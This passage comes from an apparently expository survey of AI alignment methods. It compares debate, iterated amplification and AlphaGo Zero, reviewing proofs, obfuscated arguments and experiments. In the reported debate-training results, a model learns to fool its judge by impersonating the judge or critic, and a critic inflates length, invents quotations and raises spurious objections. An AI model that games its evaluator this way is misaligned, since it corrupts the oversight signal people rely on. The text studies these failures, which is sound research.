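| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | upper half |

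Alice is now committed to the claim that 63 is prime. The judge works out that 63 is 7 × 9, so Bob wins. The judge has done six small additions and checked one number. For a range of about a million numbers, the judge would do 20 additions and still check only one number.

Amplification can use the same tree. H asks one copy of X for the number of primes in the lower half and another for the number in the upper half, then adds the answers. Each copy's answer depends in turn on answers for smaller ranges, which X learned earlier. This process is recursive. PSPACE can be defined either by recursion of limited depth, which corresponds to amplification, or by games of limited length, which correspond to debate, so in theory the two methods can solve the same problems. Irving and colleagues add that both make similar assumptions about people. Debate requires lying to be harder than arguing against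 a lie, while amplification requires it to be harder than asking the questions that would expose the lie.

Later work suggests that the judge may have even less to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of bits of a debate a judge has to inspect to decide it correctly grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates. However, a planner might still need an afternoon to settle a single bit about the transit system, and the result assumes that both players argue as well as possible.

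Irving and colleagues call the complexity argument an analogy, and it is weaker evidence than it might seem that debate and amplification will succeed or fail together. It shows that both methods have the same upper limit when the judge never errs and the models can compute anything. Real versions could fall short of that limit for quite different reasons.

One likely reason is that the split is hard to find. In a comment on Demski's essay, Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can split any question and combine the subanswers correctly. In the weak version, a suitable tree exists and a person can verify each step of it, but somebody else may have to find it. Amplification as Christiano and colleagues ran it needs the strong version, because the training signal comes from H's own splitting of questions. Debate needs only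 the weak version and debaters good enough to find the tree. In Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, a debater could come up with the idea of multiplying the primes and adding 1, and the judge would only have to follow the argument.

Irving and colleagues present this as an apparent advantage of debate, but say that it disappears if the Questioner in amplification also trains against the Answerer. That may be true, but then the two methods succeed or fail together partly because amplification has adopted debate's main feature. Christiano argued for debate in 2015 on the grounds that a debater can steer towards an error deep in the tree if they benefit from it, whereas the error may never come up during amplification's training.

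### Debate without the tree

Demski's objection goes further, because he was unsure that HCH is a good standard to aim for or that debate approximates it. He looked for a case for debate that needed neither assumption, starting from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that for any sufficiently terrible option, some explanation would make a person see what is wrong with it. Demski calls such an explanation a "defeater". A model that looks for defeaters can also make up bad ones that are convincing, so he assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own.

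On this view, the extra turns protect the judge from manipulation rather than add computing power. Demski imagines somebody who can check the length of a salesman's route, but who approves any route that an AI describes as "democratic" without looking at the distances. An opponent can point this out, and the judge then checks the distances. Because the judge does the checking, the debate only reaches problems in NP. That is much less than PSPACE, but it would still be useful, and it might work even if nobody could split hard questions in the way amplification requires.

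This argument has a serious gap. Demski had proposed a new scoring rule that gives a player 1 point for making an apparently decisive defeater and takes away 2 for suffering one. Under ordinary scoring, a player who has lost the argument may as well keep lying and hope to have the last word, but under Demski's rule it does better to concede. Shah objected that if every argument has some reply that convinces the judge, then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Demski agreed that this was a bigger problem than the scoring and that he had given little reason to prefer his rule. Shah had also argued that Demski's assumptions reintroduce the weak factored cognition hypothesis, but he conceded that they don't seem to.

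So Demski made it doubtful that debate and factored cognition depend on all the same things, though he did not prove that debate can work without factored cognition. Debate would work considerably better if the right objection could always correct the judge, but being correctable in this way would not help an H who can't think of subquestions.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The prime-counting game works because Bob always knows which half contains the lie. *AI safety via debate* assumes this, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than making the argument. This doesn't matter if both players can solve any problem in PSPACE, but real models can't.

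Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Bob can use a quick test to confirm that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. He has to guess which range contains a factor, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. If the number had been prime, an honest Alice could have made the same 100 claims and Bob would have failed in the same way, so the judge learns almost nothing from his failure. A judge who understood the quick test could run it, but many questions have no such test.

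Barnes described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. It puts the central claim of debate in doubt, since lying is easier here than refuting the lie, even though the judge makes no mistake. Amplification is vulnerable too, because H might accept all 100 claims if each copy of X reports that it found no factor in its range. But unlike amplification, debate rewards debaters for producing such arguments if the arguments win.

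Two later protocols respond to the problem. Brown-Cohen and others proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest player needs only a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computation, and the dishonest one gains no advantage from having exponentially more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination. Alice works through a long computation that may involve chance, stating at each step how probable the next result is. If Bob disputes a step, the debate stops there and the judge settles that claim by consulting human judgement. Because Alice states probabilities, the method also helps with a difficulty Irving and colleagues left open. In a simulation that involves chance, a dishonest player could pick a series of lucky outcomes, each plausible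 alone, that together lead to almost any result. The protocol suits questions that someone could settle by a procedure of manageable length, but most informal arguments have no such procedure.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. As *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes it, Alice (the prover) splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue, and she benefits if she finds one where Bob's estimate is badly wrong. With the 600-digit number, Bob no longer has to locate the factor. He can say that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor, and Alice can't exploit this because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

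The guarantee covers only "stable" arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the main claim. Alice's 100 ranges do not form a stable argument because, as with the 100 independent subanswers earlier, a 99% probability for each gives only 37% for all of them together. An honest player who needs all 100 steps may therefore be unable to prove a true claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a related limit: if the judge can only answer queries, and nobody can inspect how the judge reasons, a measure called fractional block sensitivity determines which problems this kind of recursive debate can settle efficiently. Roughly, it counts the separate ways in which changing some of the judge's answers would reverse the conclusion.

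Guan and Hou tried and failed to train small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game. The models debated questions about long passages of text, with stronger models standing in for the human who settles the final claims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover's reward was roughly zero or negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find. This seems premature, since the theory can't really be tested with models that cannot yet split a claim coherently, and they list model size and shallow debates among their limitations.

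### Debates between models that don't train

Most experiments have used debate only at test time. People or existing models argue, and the researchers measure whether the judge gets more answers right. This tests the amplification step, whether debate makes a better evaluator, but not what a model would learn from the verdicts.

The early results depended largely on what the judge could see. Several studies used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022 Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges. In 2023 Michael and others hid the passage from the judges and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did better when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and others got good results with model debaters, again with a hidden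 passage, and found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. That same year Kenton, Siegel and others gave debaters and judge the same information in tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, which is useful but different from helping the judge reason.

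Their own experiment gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and compared debate with consultancy. The last column gives the change in a score out of 100 that weighs the judge's handling of right and wrong solutions equally:

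| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

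In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. But people who worked with AI assistants showed a similar pattern, doing worse when they deferred to the assistants.

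Removing the rebuttals at test time made no measurable difference for these models, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The complexity argument, however, depends on long debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, so they could measure how often debate corrected judges who were wrong and how often it misled judges who were right.

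Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is real, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested something like this in 2018 as a remedy for biased judges.

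Models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this could be due to chance. When panels of similar model judges discussed a debate among themselves, a judge who alone had the right answer changed it more often than a judge who alone had the wrong one. This is a concern because debate relies on the truth being easier to defend.

### Training the debaters

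In 2024, Arnesen and others trained debaters by self-play on a version of QuALITY with two possible answers per question, and found that judges became more accurate. Each debater had to argue for the answer it was assigned, which was wrong half the time. The experiment therefore measured whether better debaters help a judge, not whether a model learns to give better answers itself.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the original proposal. The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique of it as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was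 the remaining share. In this setup, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the judge but no critic, and separately with the correct answers as the reward.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. She began adding remarks to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included them. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers were used as the reward. The gain of two percentage points is small, but it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because on tasks with no known answers nobody could measure accuracy and stop training before it fell.

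Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which fixed the problem but could stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because his reward for winning overrode the instruction. In a related experiment by Wells and others, also in 2026, Alice's counterpart became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

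When the judge was much weaker, unable to reason before deciding and limited to fewer than fifty words for its verdict, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice rebut him made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the stronger judge and one critique. A longer debate helped here, unlike in the test-time experiments of Elasky and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues found no such advantage with the stronger judge.

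They also trained Bob separately on the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, but when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. This suggests that the judge was the weak point more than the debater. A shortage of good judges would limit amplification too, since H has to recognise a good combination of subanswers. To that extent, the experiment fits the idea that debate and amplification would succeed or fail together.

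Of these experiments, this one comes closest to completing the loop in Christiano's definition, though with a model in place of the human. The critic makes the judge a better evaluator, Alice learns from the verdicts, and the same improving model writes the next critique. It seems essential that the critic improves too, since in preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn alongside Alice, debate did no better than training with no critic.

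## AlphaGo: the same loop with a different source of truth

Training by debate can fail because a player learns to fool the judge. AlphaGo, the last method on Leike's list, avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who won. Otherwise it looks a lot like Christiano's framework. A network chooses moves with the help of a search, learns to imitate the search's choices, and then guides a stronger search. How informative this resemblance is depends on which version of AlphaGo we mean and how much the method relies on the rules.

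### Four programs called AlphaGo

Leike wrote only "AlphaGo", but DeepMind built several programs with that name. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tell them apart:

| Program | Best-known result | Learned from human games? | Learned from its own search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | Yes | No |
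| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | Yes | In part |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | Yes, at the start | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | No | Yes |

AlphaGo Fan used two networks. The policy network, which suggested moves, first learned to predict what human experts would play and then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned to predict who would win those games. DeepMind then combined both networks with a tree search to play matches. The search looked ahead and found better moves, but neither network learned from the results. So AlphaGo Fan had something like an amplification step, but no distillation step to complete the loop.

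AlphaGo Lee came closer because its value network learned from quick games played by the whole program instead of the policy network alone, and DeepMind repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues call this an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's method.

Leike's example therefore works for AlphaGo Zero, the program Christiano named in his reply, but not for the version that beat Fan Hui. Whether a program learned from human games makes no difference here. AlphaGo Master started from human games and AlphaGo Zero from random play, but both searched during training and learned from the results, and Christiano's formula allows either starting point.

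### How a search changes the network's mind

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, p and v. For any position, p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its averages for all the moves that led there. At each step the simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

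score(a) = Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability that the network assigned to the move. N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant k controls how widely the search explores. Everything after Q(a) is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the values found by searching gradually outweigh the network's initial probabilities.

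Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The search finds that B is slightly better, with an average value of 0.16 against 0.10 for A. If these averages stay fixed and k is 1, the visits develop like this:

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38 | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 |
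| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.225 | 0.16 + 0.065 = 0.225 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17 | 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 |

After ten simulations the visits still match the network's preference. After 1,600, B has three quarters of them. The shares of visits, 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, become the new target for the network, written π. (This applies to the first 30 moves of a training game, when the program chooses moves in proportion to their visits. From then on it plays whichever move has the most.)

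When the game ends, the program stores each position with its π and with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. In the example, it is 0.99 with the old probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network learned to give 0.25 and 0.75. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

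The next time a similar position comes up, the network should favour B from the start. The search can then use more of its 1,600 simulations to explore what happens after B.

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. To measure how much the search contributed, Silver and colleagues also entered this network in a tournament without search, so that it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055, while the full program's was 5,185. A 200-point lead in Elo corresponds to winning about three games in four. If the scale holds across such a large gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

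Still, the network's rating of 3,055 is only a little below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which searched before every move and ran on 176 graphics processors. So the network keeps only part of what each search finds, but after enough rounds it plays nearly as well without search as AlphaGo Fan did with it, which is what distillation is supposed to achieve.

### The two loops side by side

Christiano made the comparison himself in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he first published on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind announced the program. Its parts line up with those of the 2018 experiment as follows:

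| Role | Iterated amplification in 2018 | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | X | The network that outputs p and v |
| What coordinates many uses of the model | H | The tree search |
| What the model evaluates along the way | Subquestions | Positions that could arise later |
| The improved answer | H's answer after hearing from X | The shares of visits, π |
| Distillation | X learns to predict that answer | The network learns to predict π and z |
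| The source of the standard | How H splits and combines | The rules of Go |

AlphaGo Zero has no counterpart to H', the model that saved the expert's time, because a tree search can run millions of times without human effort.

Silver and colleagues describe the same cycle in older terms from reinforcement learning. They call the search a "policy improvement operator" and say that training projects the improved policy back into the network. They also mention that Guo and others had earlier trained a network to imitate a tree search on Atari games. That search never used the trained network, so the network had a fixed target. This earlier work is a useful contrast because it has both help and training but doesn't meet Christiano's definition, which also requires repeating them.

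Anthony and others proposed the general method, called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a few months before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. They separate planning from generalisation. Tree search plans in particular positions, a neural network learns from many of these plans to choose good moves in positions it hasn't seen, and the network then guides further searches.

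Christiano and colleagues suggest seeing both expert iteration and iterated amplification as relatives of dynamic programming, a standard technique in which a program solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers in a table, and looks them up when solving larger versions. In the puzzle of the bus rides, the table would list where every short journey ends. For Go, it would need an entry for each of about 10^172 possible positions, so a neural network replaces the table and generalises from the positions it has seen. This makes the method practical, but the network's answers can be wrong for positions that nobody has ever looked up.

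Christiano's 2017 description of AlphaGo Zero contains two slips. He wrote that p and v "are trained with supervised learning" and that the program uses search once it has them. This is arguably fair for a single update, but it suggests that training came before search, as it did in AlphaGo Fan. In AlphaGo Zero, the network starts with random weights and every training game uses search. The comparison with amplification doesn't depend on these slips, because Christiano goes on to describe p as chasing a target that moves as p improves. If it did, they would be serious, because AlphaGo Fan has no loop.

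Christiano also wrote that the amplification step includes "using a rollout to see who wins". A rollout is a fast, partly random game that a program plays to the end to estimate who is ahead. Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that earlier versions of the program used rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero relies on its network instead. Christiano may have meant the full training games, but those supply z for the distillation step and are not part of the search that chooses a move.

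This correction matters slightly more, because it makes the two amplification steps more alike than Christiano's description suggests. Except when the search occasionally reaches a finished position, its conclusions rest on the network's own estimates, just as H's answers rest on X's. If each search played games out to the end, its conclusions would be continually checked against the rules. The main difference between the two methods lies in what happens after amplification.

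### What Go shows about the loop

AlphaGo Zero, like X, learned from a target that it helped to produce. It started from random moves, improved smoothly and was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver and colleagues report none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had suggested self-play might cause. This was good evidence, a year before the experiments on the five puzzles, that such a loop can be stable on a hard problem.

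Learning from its own searches also made the program stronger than copying people would have. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

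AlphaGo also resembles amplification in splitting the task. How good a position is depends on which positions can follow it. Suppose a player can reach three positions, and the opponent's prospects in them are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The player should choose the third, which makes the current position worth 0.2 to the player. A question about one position becomes three questions about later ones, much as a journey of thirteen rides becomes two journeys of six. The splitting always ends, because training games stop when both players pass or, at the latest, after 722 moves.

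However, nobody has to discover this way of splitting, because the rules list the legal moves. A planner comparing transit systems has no such list of subquestions. So AlphaGo Zero shows that a good split can be very powerful when the rules provide it, but it gives almost no evidence about whether people can find one for harder kinds of question.

*A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) argues that Go programs can differ in alignment as well as capability. A program that is clearly trying to win but plays badly would be aligned but not very capable. A program that gave arbitrary values to positions and then searched for ways to reach the highly valued ones would be capable but not aligned, because it would be very good at making games turn out a certain way but not at winning them.

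Something like this can happen inside AlphaGo Zero. If the network overrates a bad position, the search will look for ways to reach it. But as the search continues past that position, the values it finds tend to correct the mistake. AlexMennen concludes that the search improves both capability and alignment, while retraining the network, which only approximates the search, makes both a little worse. The program succeeds because the gains are larger than the losses. He thinks iterated amplification should aim for the same balance, with each amplification step repairing any damage done by the distillation before it.

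This lesson is useful because it replaces an impossible standard (perfect copying) with one that a system might meet. But it depends on the repairs happening. A search corrects a bad estimate only if the estimates for later positions are better. If the network's estimates for those positions are also wrong, the search won't correct the mistake, which will last until the result of a game reveals it.

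### What the rules of Go supply

AlphaGo Zero meets all three requirements of the strict definition, and it also evaluates a position by evaluating later positions. It fails only the further requirement that the standard for a good answer come from a human.

That failure matters. When OpenAI announced the 2018 experiment, it explained that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. From this point of view, calling AlphaGo Zero an instance of amplification is somewhat misleading, because AlphaGo Zero already has the kind of signal that amplification is meant to build.

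The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move, so the search can try moves without playing them in the actual game. They also determine z at the end of every game and let DeepMind test each new network, which had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could produce training data. A network no stronger than the current one would pass this test by luck only about 2% of the time. Two models that compare transit systems can't be tested this way, because somebody would have to know which comparison was better.

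One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* said that tree search works as amplification because eventually someone wins, which keeps p tied to real outcomes. Another asked whether Christiano's model isn't grounded too, since at some point the human answers without its help. A reply agreed that this is true of the training data, but added that in Go, even if both players move at random, somebody wins, and the result is a fact about that game. If X gives H random subanswers, H may combine them into nonsense, and nothing in the process will reveal it. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded", and more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general. He said this was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments, whose loop had no external objective.

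He also wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped to keep AlphaGo Zero's loop but replace its tree search with another method that improves a policy while preserving alignment, such as letting a well-intentioned model think for longer.

For the transit system, a search for the design with the highest predicted satisfaction would tend to find designs that the prediction overrates, much as the Atari agent exploited errors in a frozen reward model. AlphaGo Zero also steers toward positions that its network overrates, but it then finishes the game, sometimes loses, and learns to rate those positions lower. The city would have to wait years for the equivalent of z, the result of the game.

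Distillation is also easier in Go. DeepMind could use whatever training produced the strongest player, since nobody minded how the network chose its moves. One commenter thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of Christiano's approach and that the necessary restrictions would slow development considerably. He guessed there was a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned system this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 30% chance that ten times as long would be enough. His estimates assume a narrow definition of the approach, but AlphaGo Zero's success gives no reason to raise them.

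### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether an external objective makes the loop trustworthy in Go. They studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained much like AlphaGo Zero. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

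The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour even on expensive home equipment, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

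For most of a typical game, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. So the network is wrong about a whole series of positions, and a search that relies on its estimates repeats the error. More searching helps, as the falling win rates show, but much less than one would hope. This is the weak point in AlexMennen's account of how the search repairs the network.

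People can use the adversary's strategy too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo isn't the only Go program with such weaknesses. Timbers and others trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in 65% of games when it ran 800 simulations per move.

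KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (at first 0.08%) from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, in case the original design caused the weakness.

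| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
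| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the amount of search varies and has a large effect. The new attacker that won 81% of games against a defender running 512 simulations won almost none when the defender ran 4,096. The defences also made attacks require more compute, but none stopped every attack. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring, which a human beginner can learn to handle. In the trick without a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture.

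In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but as with HCH, actual training may end up far from the ideal. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that always faces an opponent with the same habits may never meet the situations in which those habits lose the game. The winner was always determined correctly under the rules, but this could correct the network only in positions that came up, and rings of this kind rarely did.

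Christiano and colleagues have a similar problem with the distribution D, which has to cover every question that matters. Their problem is harder because bad answers are harder to recognise. Once somebody plays the ring against KataGo, the result of the game shows that its judgement was wrong, but if somebody asks the transport planner about people who work at night, the planner still has to recognise a bad answer. Defending KataGo against a known attack takes little computing power, but Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to train the defence. Finding rare failures during distillation will probably also take an overseer more work than correcting them.

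### Proofs instead of wins

The same kind of loop works in mathematics with a different source of truth. In a formal language such as Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes theorem proving as a kind of game. The state of the proof corresponds to the position on the board, and each step, called a tactic, corresponds to a move. There is no opponent, so expert iteration doesn't depend on self-play here.

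DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example, and several people who worked on AlphaGo Zero, including David Silver, also worked on it. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The system automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal language, then learned to find proofs of them through reinforcement learning (Nature Asia, 2025). Together with a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have earned a silver medal.

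AlphaProof can train a second time for a particularly hard problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof then trains on the problem and variants of it instead of the 80 million general statements. It can therefore improve its model to solve a single problem, whereas AlphaGo Zero stops learning once a match begins.

Other provers don't use elaborate search. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a model that writes several complete proofs of each statement, is rewarded for each based on the Lean compiler's output, and learns to write more proofs like those that earn high rewards. The model trains on statements it had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. This range makes sense because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves and little from those it nearly always solves.

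The checker also makes the model more capable by picking out correct proofs from many attempts. Suppose a model proves a statement in one attempt out of eight. If it makes 32 independent attempts and Lean checks each one, the chance of getting at least one proof is 1 − (7/8)³², or about 99%. The model with the checker is therefore far stronger than a single call to the model, although nobody has split the problem into parts. If this counts as an amplification step, most of the help comes from Lean.

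Some researchers use the older name, "expert iteration", for their method. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which is part of this line of work, cites a 2024 paper on the prover InternLM2.5-StepProver whose title includes the term and refers to a large collection of Lean problems.

In all these systems, Lean plays the role that the rules play in Go. It is very reliable in this role, because a confident tone or an invented quotation has no effect on whether it accepts a proof. But Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement is what somebody wanted to know. Suppose an automatic translation turns "there are infinitely many primes" into "for every whole number n, there is a prime no greater than n + 2". The number 2 always satisfies this, so the proof is trivial, and Lean will correctly accept it.

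Such a mistake hardly matters for training because, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* points out, a mistranslated statement is still a valid proposition to practise on. But if someone wants an answer to the original question, the mistake makes the proof worthless, and a person who understands the question has to catch it.

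## What the human contributes

In most of the methods on Leike's list, people do much more than check a translation into formal language. Leike describes all of the methods as "with a human in the loop", but that phrase covers several jobs, and within one method a person can do some of them and a machine the rest.

A person can start the process with something aligned, choose how to split a task, combine the answers, judge the results, or set the standard for a good answer. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the human, H, does nearly all of this at first. As the model, X, improves, H mostly coordinates copies of it. Later, H might delegate the choice of subquestions and use X to help combine the answers.

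Leike's five methods distribute the work differently:

| Method | Who splits the task | Who combines the parts | Who judges the result | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The players, by choosing what to dispute | The judge | The judge | The judge's verdicts |
| Factored cognition | People, a program or a model | Usually whoever asked the subquestions | Nobody, unless designers add a check | The way the answers are combined |
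| Imitating expert reasoning | The expert, then a model that copies the expert | The expert, then the same model | Nobody separately | The expert's demonstrations |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user, who splits only the evaluation | The user | The user, with assistants | The user's verdicts |
| AlphaGo Zero | The tree search | The tree search | The rules of Go | The rules of Go |

Imitating expert reasoning also starts from a person, and recursive reward modelling starts from an agent that the user can judge without help. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so its designers contributed the search and the choice of game. Nobody did work like H's during training.

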